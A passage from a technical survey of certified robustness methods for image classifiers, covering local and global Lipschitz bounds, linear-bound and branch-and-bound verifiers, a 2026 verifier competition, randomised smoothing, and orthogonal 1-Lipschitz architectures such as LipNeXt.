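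If a neuron's input cannot rise above zero, its ReLU outputs zero throughout the ball and cannot pass on any change. We can then delete its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. With $S_k$ for the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for every neuron of layer $k$ whose output can change and a 0 for the others, the local bound is

$$L_{\text{local}}\le\|W_nS_{n-1}\|\cdot\|S_{n-1}W_{n-1}S_{n-2}\|\cdots\|S_1W_1\|.$$

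Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so this bound is never larger than the norm product. Huang and colleagues also cap each ReLU at a threshold that the network learns. A neuron whose input stays above its threshold has a constant output too, so its row and column can also be deleted.

Their worked example is a network with three inputs, weight matrices $W_1=W_2=\mathrm{diag}(3,2,1)$ and $W_3=(1\;\,1\;\,1)$, and every threshold equal to 1. The product of the spectral norms is $3\cdot3\cdot\sqrt3=9\sqrt3$, or about 15.6. The input is $(1,-1,0)$ and the radius is 0.1.

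| Neuron | Range after $W_1$ | After first capped ReLU | Range after $W_2$ | After second capped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third neuron of each layer can change. After the deletions, the only nonzero entry left in each matrix is a 1, so the local bound is 1. This bound is exact because the network computes $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ in this ball.

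Most of this gain is unavailable to any global method. At the input $(0.1,0.1,0.1)$ no neuron is constant, and the slope is $\sqrt{9^2+4^2+1^2}$, or about 9.9, which is the network's true global Lipschitz constant. A perfect global method would therefore lower the bound from 15.6 to 9.9. The rest of the reduction, from 9.9 to 1, comes from bounding sensitivity only near the input.

The caps matter a great deal here. With ordinary ReLUs, the first neuron would pass on every change, so only the second could be deleted, and the local bound would be $9\sqrt2$, or about 12.7. The true local constant would be about 9.1.

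An ordinary ReLU that stays on throughout the ball acts as the identity, so one could multiply the neighbouring matrices before taking a norm, which would account for misaligned directions. But some neurons usually can switch, so the network has to be split into a sum of terms, four for three weight matrices. Huang and colleagues point out that the norms of these terms can add up to more than the product of the matrices' norms, so their method leaves the always-on neurons in place.

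### The gain in trained networks

The reduction is much smaller in real networks than in the example. Huang and colleagues compared global bounds with average local bounds for a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional and two dense layers, trained in several ways. Adversarial training uses perturbed images found by an attack. BCP, a 2020 method by Lee, Lee and Park, trains with a global Lipschitz bound and interval ranges. Certified accuracy is measured at radius 36/255.

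| Training | Global bound | Local bound | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.52 billion | 481 million | 35.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 22,700 | 18,500 | 70.8% | 0% |
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Local bound | 7.89 | 6.68 | 64.8% | 54.3% |

For the standard network, the local bound is about a third of the global one, which is still far too large for any certificate. The method deletes neurons but still multiplies norms, so the bound still includes the error caused by misaligned directions. For the BCP network, switching to the local bound after training raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Most of the improvement to 54.3% came from using the local bound during training, which let the network learn to make more neurons constant.

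In 2021 these were the best results of their kind. With MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero, certified accuracy rose to 60.7%, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier method. On MNIST, at the much larger radius of 1.58, the local bound raised certified accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, it raised accuracy only from 22.4% to 23.4%.

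The norms in a local bound depend on the input, so they must be computed for each image, while a global bound needs them only once per network. On the six convolutional layers, power iteration took an average of 355 to 928 steps to converge, depending on the layer, or about 4,200 steps per image in total. Huang and colleagues save time by skipping images that the global bound already certifies (51.0%) and images on which an attack succeeds (35.2%), which leaves 13.8% of the test set. For a smaller network with four convolutional layers, certifying the whole test set took seven minutes.

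Power iteration approaches each norm from below, so these certificates are not strictly proofs. A strict version would need a guaranteed upper bound for every layer and every remaining image. Computing norms could then become a bottleneck, even for a network whose global norms take only seconds.

### Estimates that certify nothing

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the largest slope in the ball instead of bounding it. It takes the largest slope in each of many batches of random points and extrapolates from these maxima with extreme-value statistics. This requires one gradient calculation per point, repeated for every input, and grows only in proportion to the computation needed to run the network. The result can be a useful estimate of robustness, but it is not an upper bound on the slope.

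Random sampling is especially poor at finding steep regions in high dimensions. Suppose a neuron switches on only if the perturbation moves at least a tenth of the radius in one direction. An attacker can easily do this, but a random point in a ball with 3,072 dimensions has a less than one in 50 million chance of moving that far, because its length is spread over so many directions. A million samples would almost certainly fail to switch the neuron on, however steep the network becomes once it is on.

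### Bounding the output with straight lines

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) bound the margin directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a neuron's input $v$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. On this range, ReLU lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha v\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A neuron that cannot switch needs no such lines, since its ReLU is already linear on the whole range.

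The calculation starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU that enters with a positive weight by its lower line, and each ReLU that enters with a negative weight by its upper line. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a linear function of the input, $a\cdot x'+c$, that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its smallest value there is

$$a\cdot x+c-\varepsilon\,\|a\|,$$

and the input is robust if this is positive for every competing class. The calculation uses no spectral norms.

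The earlier example $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ shows the benefit. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but any global bound that uses only ReLU's slopes is at least 2. Take the input 0 and the radius 1, so that both neurons can switch. The upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is $(1-x)/2$. If the lower line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has slope $\alpha=0$, then $f(x)$ is at least $-(1-x)/2$, whose smallest value is −1, the true minimum of $f$ on $[-1,1]$. With $\alpha=1$ the bound is −2, no better than the Lipschitz bound. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

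All the ranges and lines depend on the input and the radius, so they must be recomputed for each new image. Finding the range of one neuron takes about as much work as running the layers before it, and the method must do this for every neuron. In a dense network, doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by about eight, and doubling the depth by about four. GPUs handle this well because most of it is matrix products.

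The gap between the two lines introduces an error at every neuron that can switch, and these errors accumulate across layers. Linear bounds can therefore be worse than the global Lipschitz bound, unlike the bound of Huang and colleagues.

### Exact answers

To remove this error, we can describe each ReLU exactly with a variable $z$ that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. For a neuron with input $v$ between $l$ and $u$, the output $h$ must satisfy

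$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge v,\qquad h\le u\,z,\qquad h\le v-l\,(1-z).$$

These conditions force $h=v$ if $z=1$ and $h=0$ if $z=0$. An integer-programming solver then searches for the smallest margin in the ball. If it finishes, it either proves that the input is robust or finds an adversarial perturbation. The solver has to start again for every input, and $k$ neurons that can switch give it up to $2^k$ combinations to consider. Tighter ranges help because every neuron they fix removes a variable.

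Branch-and-bound verifiers combine this exactness with the speed of linear bounds. If the linear bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks a neuron that can switch and splits the problem into one part with the neuron on and one with it off. That neuron's ReLU is linear in each part, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier repeats this until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, one split is enough. If the first neuron is on, $x$ is not negative, so the second neuron must be off. Such verifiers rule out activation patterns that never occur in this way, which semidefinite global bounds cannot do. In the worst case, the number of parts still doubles with every neuron that can switch.

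Huang and colleagues ran the best-known of these verifiers, α,β-CROWN, on a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 neurons, trained with adversarial examples and a penalty that discourages neurons from switching. The network classified only 57.4% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 52.4% under attack, and α,β-CROWN certified 51.1%, leaving only 1.3% of the test images undecided. Verification took about 150 GPU hours, compared with seven minutes for their local Lipschitz bound. On an adversarially trained network without the penalty, α,β-CROWN certified no images.

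### The 2026 verifier competition

Verifiers have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. For each task, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track solved. It had also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 with 3,108.

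One entry, SuperSimple, used linear bounds without branching and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of this gap arose because some benchmarks excluded tasks that plain linear bounds could solve. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these allow only one pixel to change. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify if the perturbation affects the whole image. Kaulen contributed six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. As in most of the competition's image tasks, every colour value could change by up to a fixed amount. The verifier reached no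 answer in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, including 14.3% of those for the hardest network.

Those undecided images alone would take about 35 days on one machine. Kaulen calls complete verification a major computational bottleneck for progress on certifiable networks. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 tasks from these networks. Kaulen had chosen the tasks to include many hard ones.

Soundness is a concern here too. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which ranked fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. False proofs are hard to detect if no tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, so it is hard to tell from this benchmark whether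 the extra proofs are false. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that others can check.

### A global and a local method on the same networks

Murray compared the global Lipschitz bound with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, on five image classifiers. GPUPoly works with a limit on the change in each pixel value rather than with Euclidean distance, so Murray gave it the largest limit that keeps every allowed perturbation inside the Euclidean ball. The table gives this limit in steps of an 8-bit pixel value, and certified accuracy ignoring the network's rounding errors.

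| Model | Euclidean radius | GPUPoly's limit per value | Global bound | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.7 steps | 95.40% | 97.09% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 2.3 steps | 79.54% | 49.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0.65 steps | 35.95% | 41.26% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 2.7 steps | 75.37% | 74.46% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 2.7 steps | 71.25% | 54.54% |

GPUPoly had the easier task because it had to rule out far fewer perturbations. On CIFAR-10, its limit on the change to each colour value is less than one 8-bit step, so the region contains no other 8-bit image. The Euclidean ball also contains images in which one value changes by 35 steps. The smaller region may therefore explain GPUPoly's lead of about five points on CIFAR-10, but it cannot explain the deficit of 30 points on Fashion MNIST, since a larger region would only have lowered GPUPoly's score.

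However, the networks were trained with Leino and colleagues' certificate as part of the objective, which favours the global bound. The comparison shows that a global bound that takes little compute can compete with a local method on networks trained for that bound, but not that it could on other networks.

The global method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor. Computing the spectral norms, which is done only once, adds at most 4.8 milliseconds per image when spread over the test set. On a data-centre GPU, GPUPoly took 104 to 631 milliseconds per image in the 64-bit setting, which reaches the accuracies in the table. The 32-bit setting took 92 to 547 milliseconds, but GPUPoly then loses much of its accuracy to rounding on most of the models.

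On CIFAR-10, the global bound certifies 46.1% of the test images, including some that the network misclassifies, and attacks break at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided. Some of them may be robust, and a tighter local method might certify those.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input, avoids weight norms and bounds on individual neurons. The noise in every input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network's answer for the clean image. If a noisy copy gets the winning class with probability $p$ above one half, the certified radius is

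$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

This is also a Lipschitz argument, because for any network, adding the noise makes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ a function of the input with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance $r$, then $p=\Phi(r/\sigma)$ and the formula gives exactly $r$.

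Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, $p$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about $2.5\,\sigma$. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about $3.8\,\sigma$. The computation per input is the number of copies times the computation for one run. It grows no faster than the network, but every new image needs its own set of copies.

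Each certificate also has its own chance of being false. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. More noise allows a larger radius for the same $p$, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers $p$ and the accuracy of the vote.

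## Can training make the cheap bound tight enough?

The methods so far look for a better bound for fixed weights. Training can instead change the weights. If it keeps the layers' norms small and their product close to the network's true Lipschitz constant, the product is enough for useful certificates, and each certificate still takes only one forward pass.

### Penalties and normalisation

The simplest approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalise

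$$\frac\beta2\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$$

for every weight matrix. The penalty is zero only if $W$ preserves the length of every vector, so that all its singular values are 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty alone replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. But the classification loss also moves the weights at every step, so the singular values end up only near 1.

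Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by dividing each matrix by its spectral norm. The norm product is then 1, but this bound is no tighter than before. In the alternating network from earlier, the two matrices become diag(1, 1/3) and diag(1/3, 1). Over ten layers the true Lipschitz constant is 1/243, so the product is still 243 times too large.

Normalising the weights of a trained network that has no biases doesn't change its certified radii, because it divides the margins and the Lipschitz bound by the same factor. Normalisation helps only during training, where it prevents the margins from being increased by scaling up the weights.

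### Training on the certificate

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the certificate into the training loss. For a desired radius $c$, they add $\sqrt2\,c\,L$ to the score of every wrong class before applying the usual classification loss, where $L$ is the current norm product. Suppose the right class leads by 3 and $c$ is 0.141. If $L=10$, the wrong scores rise by 2 and the right class still leads by 1. If $L=100$, they rise by 20 and the right class trails by 17. Training can reduce this loss by lowering $L$ or by raising the margin. Doubling the last layer's weights can't turn a failed certificate into a valid one, because it doubles both the margin and the added amount.

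The radius $c$ also controls a trade-off. If it is extremely large, the best network is one that gives every input the same scores.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared this method with norm penalties on a 16-layer network that classifies photographs of house numbers. Under attacks of size 0.5, accuracy was 21.0% with ordinary weight decay, 17.9% with the Parseval penalty, 20.4% with a penalty on spectral norms, and 55.1% with the certificate in the loss. Adding the certificate reduced clean accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4%. They argue that the penalties did so little because they do not enlarge the margins, and because the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, cancel the penalties' effect on the weights.

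The globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues use an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any competitor could reach relative to the winner within the chosen radius $\varepsilon$:

$$F_\bot(x)=\max_{j\ne y}\big(F_j(x)+L_{y,j}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The network certifies an input if the winning score is higher than $F_\bot$, the score of the extra class. This class is never the correct label in the training data, so an ordinary classification loss penalises every image that the network misclassifies or fails to certify. A second version of the loss has separate terms for correctness and robustness, and a weight to balance them.

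Both methods need new norms after every weight update. They start each power iteration from the vector the previous one produced and take only one or a few steps. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as adding one image to each training batch. The computed norms may be too low, but this does no harm during training because only the finished network needs a guaranteed upper bound.

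Leino and colleagues measured how long training took on CIFAR-10, mostly on an RTX 3080 graphics card. KW, a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter, trains with a convex relaxation of the network. BCP is the interval-range method described in the previous section. The total time is the time per pass through the training data multiplied by the number of passes.

| Training | Time per pass | Passes | Total time | Memory per image | Certified accuracy |
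|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8 s | 115 | 3.5 min | 2.5 MB | 0% |
| Globally robust | 6.9 s | 800 | 92 min | 3.6 MB | 58.4% |
| BCP | 47.5 s | 200 | 158 min | 12.7 MB | 51.3% |
| KW | 516.8 s | 60 | 517 min | 100.9 MB | 50.9% |

Each pass takes almost four times as long as in standard training, and the network needs seven times as many passes, so most of the extra time comes from the larger number of passes.

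### How tight the bound becomes

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how loose the bound was at each stage of certification for a small convolutional network. After standard training, the product of the layers' norms was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find. When the certificate was included in the training loss, the ratio fell to 1.42. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median size of the perturbations that fooled the standard network, 0.97.

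The globally robust networks show a similar improvement. Their norm products were 2.3 on MNIST, 15.8 on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 on Tiny ImageNet, and searches found slopes of 1.9, 11.0 and 5.9. The products are therefore at most 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 times the true Lipschitz constants.

A tight constant doesn't guarantee that every robust input gets a certificate. Tobler and colleagues trained a dense MNIST network with the method of Leino and colleagues. Attacks at radius 0.3 failed on 97.46% of the test images, and 95.74% were certified, so at most 1.72% are robust but uncertified. For the dense CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, 20.5% of the images remained undecided, which Murray takes as a sign that the global bound is loose for that network.

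Both of these networks use ReLU and ordinary matrices whose norms training has kept small. 1-Lipschitz layers, which are designed never to increase distances, can tighten the bound further.

### Orthogonal matrices and the Cayley transform

A square matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^\top Q=I$. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values are 1. Orthogonal layers stretch every direction equally, so neighbouring layers cannot be misaligned. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm is 1, the same as the product of the norms.

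The difficulty is to keep a matrix orthogonal while gradient descent changes its entries. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutions in 2021, solves this by training an unrestricted square matrix $\theta$ and computing the weights from it:

$$A=\theta-\theta^\top,\qquad Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$. For any vector $x$, this makes $x^\top Ax$ equal to its own negative, so it must be zero, and $Ax$ is perpendicular to $x$. By Pythagoras,

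$$\|(I+A)x\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|Ax\|^2=\|(I-A)x\|^2.$$

The first equality shows that $I+A$ sends no nonzero vector to zero, so it is invertible. Any vector $y$ therefore equals $(I+A)x$ for some $x$, and $Qy=(I-A)x$ has the same length as $y$. So $Q$ is orthogonal for every $\theta$.

For example,

$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\ \tfrac12&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

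The result is a rotation by about 53 degrees. A training step can change $\theta$ freely, and the next $Q$ is again a rotation.

The transform requires a matrix inverse in every layer at every training step, and training must also compute gradients through that inverse. In a convolutional layer with circular padding, the transform applies to each frequency block separately, so the example layer from earlier needs more than 500 inverses of 64 × 64 complex matrices. The resulting kernel is usually as large as the image. Brau and colleagues note that the network therefore has to run the layer in frequency space even after training, using a Fourier transform and its inverse.

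### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL, 2022) avoid the inverse. They rescale each column of an unrestricted matrix $V$:

$$W=V D^{-1/2},\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j\big|(V^\top V)_{ij}\big|,$$

where $D$ is diagonal. To see why $W$ never lengthens a vector, write $G=V^\top V$ and use the fact that $|y_iy_j|$ is at most $(y_i^2+y_j^2)/2$. For every vector $y$,

$$\|Vy\|^2=\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,y_iy_j\le\sum_{i,j}|G_{ij}|\,\frac{y_i^2+y_j^2}2=\sum_iD_{ii}\,y_i^2.$$

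With $y=D^{-1/2}x$, the left side is $\|Wx\|^2$ and the right side is $\|x\|^2$, so the formula guarantees a norm of at most 1 without iteration.

For $V=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, $D$ is $\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$ and $W$ is the identity matrix. Spectral normalisation would instead give $\mathrm{diag}(1,1/3)$. AOL differs because it scales each column separately, which makes $W$ orthogonal whenever the columns of $V$ are perpendicular.

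If the columns of $V$ are not perpendicular, $W$ is only partly orthogonal. For the matrix $V$ with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), $V^\top V$ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), which each sum to 45, so both columns of $V$ are divided by $\sqrt{45}$. The singular values of $W$ are then 1 and 1/3, and a perturbation in the direction of the smaller one still shrinks to a third of its length. Hu and colleagues report that training makes these layers nearly orthogonal in practice.

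### What ReLU loses

Even with orthogonal matrices, a ReLU network can be much less steep than its bound allows, because ReLU removes the part of a change that reaches inactive neurons. If half of the neurons in each layer are inactive and changes spread evenly over them all, each layer halves the squared length of a change. After ten layers, the change has 1/32 of its original length, while the norm product is still 1. A network trained with this bound therefore gets smaller margins than the bound allows.

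The absolute value function is a simple example. With ReLU we can write it as

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The norm product for $|x|$ is 2 and the true Lipschitz constant is 1, as with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ earlier. Scaling both weight matrices to spectral norm 1 turns the function into $|x|/2$, which halves the margin.

MinMax, the activation that sorts pairs of values, avoids this loss. It replaces each pair $(a,b)$ with its larger and smaller value, so it changes only their order. A small change in the input keeps its full length, unless the two values are equal. The absolute value now needs no factor of 1/2:

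$$x\;\to\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(x,-x)\;\to\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|x|,-|x|)\;\to\;|x|.$$

The first and last steps have norm 1, so the product is 1 and exact.

In a network of square orthogonal layers with MinMax, the margin between classes $y$ and $j$ has a gradient of norm exactly $\|w_y-w_j\|$ at almost every input, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are rows of the last matrix. A semidefinite bound or a local Lipschitz bound therefore could not be any smaller. The certified radius can still be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because the gradient can change direction from one input to another. For example, $|x|+0.5$ has slope $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at $x=0$ and never changes sign, but its certified radius at $x=0$ is only 0.5.

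Sorting isn't the only solution. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, keep ordinary activations and build the semidefinite bound of LipSDP into the weights. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, LipSDP gives the exact constant, 1, with both multipliers equal to 1. A network limited by this bound can therefore represent $|x|$ without halving it. Their sandwich layer computes

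$$h\;\mapsto\;\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation, $\Psi$ is a trainable positive diagonal matrix, and a version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices produces $A$ and $B$. The product of the weight matrices' norms can exceed 1 while the whole network stays 1-Lipschitz. Wang and Manchester prove that sandwich layers can represent every network for which LipSDP certifies the chosen bound. Training then needs no semidefinite solver, only a matrix inverse per layer.

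### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in 2026, is a 1-Lipschitz architecture with up to two billion parameters. Its weight matrices are orthogonal from the start, and the training algorithm keeps them so. An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality. LipNeXt instead turns the step into a small skew-symmetric matrix $\Delta$ and multiplies:

$$X_{\text{new}}=X\exp(\Delta),\qquad \exp(\Delta)=I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2+\tfrac16\Delta^3+\cdots.$$

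The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so $X_{\text{new}}$ is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large models train with small steps, so a few terms of its power series are enough. LipNeXt stops after $\Delta^2$ if the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ is below 0.05. It adds the $\Delta^3$ term for norms up to 0.25 and the $\Delta^4$ term for norms up to 1, and it uses the exact exponential for larger steps. The extra work per update is at most five matrix products.

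Truncating the series introduces a small error. If $\Delta$ rotates a plane by a small angle $t$, the series up to $\Delta^2$ stretches vectors in that plane by a factor of $\sqrt{1+t^4/4}$. At the limit of 0.05, this factor is at most about 1.0000002, but 10,000 such updates could raise the norm by 0.2%, which could make certificates false. LipNeXt therefore uses a singular value decomposition after every pass through the data to replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 72.3%.

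Nobody knows a similar update that acts directly on a convolution kernel, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position (one sixteenth each up, down, left and right), rotates back, and applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation. The shifts wrap around at the image's edges, so they only reorder the values and preserve the vector's length.

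Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem that a circular convolution on one channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. For a one-dimensional kernel $(p,q,r)$ on at least five positions, inputs two positions apart affect only one common output, so their columns in the layer's matrix have the dot product $pr$. The columns must be orthogonal, so $p$ or $r$ is zero. The same argument for neighbouring inputs then leaves only one nonzero weight. The theorem omits the condition that the image must be wide enough. On a circle of three positions, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances. LipNeXt does not depend on this condition, because shifts preserve distances on any circle.

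Without the shifts, LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the blocks can't combine information from different positions. Shifting all channels also lowers it, to 79.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that this discards information about where things are in the image. To help preserve that information, each block adds a trainable number to every position.

The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it did this to half of them, it would be equivalent to MinMax, because rotating a pair $(a,b)$ to $(a-b,\,a+b)/\sqrt2$, taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller value. Replacing MinMax with this activation raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a percentage point.

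### Training time on ImageNet

LipNeXt has far more parameters than earlier 1-Lipschitz networks but does not take much longer to train. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the model with one billion parameters and 17.8 minutes for the model with two billion. BRONet, an orthogonal convolutional network from 2025 with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5 minutes. LiResNet, a 2023 network with 51 million parameters, trained with a penalty on norms estimated by power iteration, takes 5.3 minutes.

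Much of the difference comes from the number formats used in training. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that modern processors handle quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format, so Hu and colleagues trained it in 32-bit arithmetic. BRONet works in frequency space and needs complex numbers, and the usual software has no fast low-precision format for them.

### Accuracy with and without a certificate

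The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, mostly the best earlier 1-Lipschitz network. All values are percentages. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
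| CIFAR-10 with generated images | BRONet, 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

LipNeXt's lead over networks of similar size on CIFAR-10 is small at the standard radius and grows at larger ones. Making LipNeXt four times larger raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding images from a generative model largely fixes it. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of this size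 requires doubling the data again.

A network with AOL layers still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 among networks trained without generated images, at 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The training loss partly determines this balance. Prach and Lampert's loss subtracts an offset from the right class's score and has a temperature that controls how strongly training keeps increasing the margin once it is large. Higher temperatures favour large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

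On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. BRONet reaches 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% with generated images. LipNeXt therefore leads the best earlier certified result by only half a point, though it used no generated images. At radius 1, a separately trained LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the much smaller LiResNet.

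LipNeXt is still much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. A standard ResNet50, with about 26 million parameters, classifies around 76% of ImageNet test images correctly. LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters, but its accuracy is 19 points lower, or 35 points lower when it is trained for radius 1.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Brau and colleagues point out that because LipNeXt uses low precision, its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. In bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, the entries 0.6 and 0.8 of the rotation from the Cayley example become 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the rounded matrix has norm 1.0016. The norms of 64 such matrices, the number in a 32-block LipNeXt, would multiply to 1.105, so radii certified with an assumed constant of 1 would be 10.5% too large.

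This problem is easy to fix after training if someone checks the finished weights, but Hu and colleagues report no such check. The largest LipNeXt has 64 weight matrices, each 5,792 by 5,792. Twelve Gram steps on all of them take about 300 trillion operations, or 15 seconds on the GPU assumed earlier. Adding an allowance for rounding would make each result a proven upper bound, and dividing each matrix by its bound would then restore the guarantee in exact arithmetic.

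Rounding while the network runs is harder to account for. Murray's rounding-aware certifier certified nothing in another 16-bit format that keeps eleven significant bits, three more than bfloat16. Processors often add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the real errors much smaller, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover this case. A user could also run the trained network in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, though it would run more slowly.

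### Does a global bound have to reduce accuracy?

Leino and colleagues prove that, for two classes and a finite set of inputs, global Lipschitz bounds can certify as much as local ones. If local bounds certify a network at radius $\varepsilon$ on every input in the set, then there is a function that gives these inputs the same classes and whose global Lipschitz constant certifies them at the same radius.

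Two certified inputs from different classes must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within $\varepsilon$ of both and would need to belong to both classes. Leino and colleagues then construct a function from the distance to the boundary between the classes. A slightly simpler one also works:

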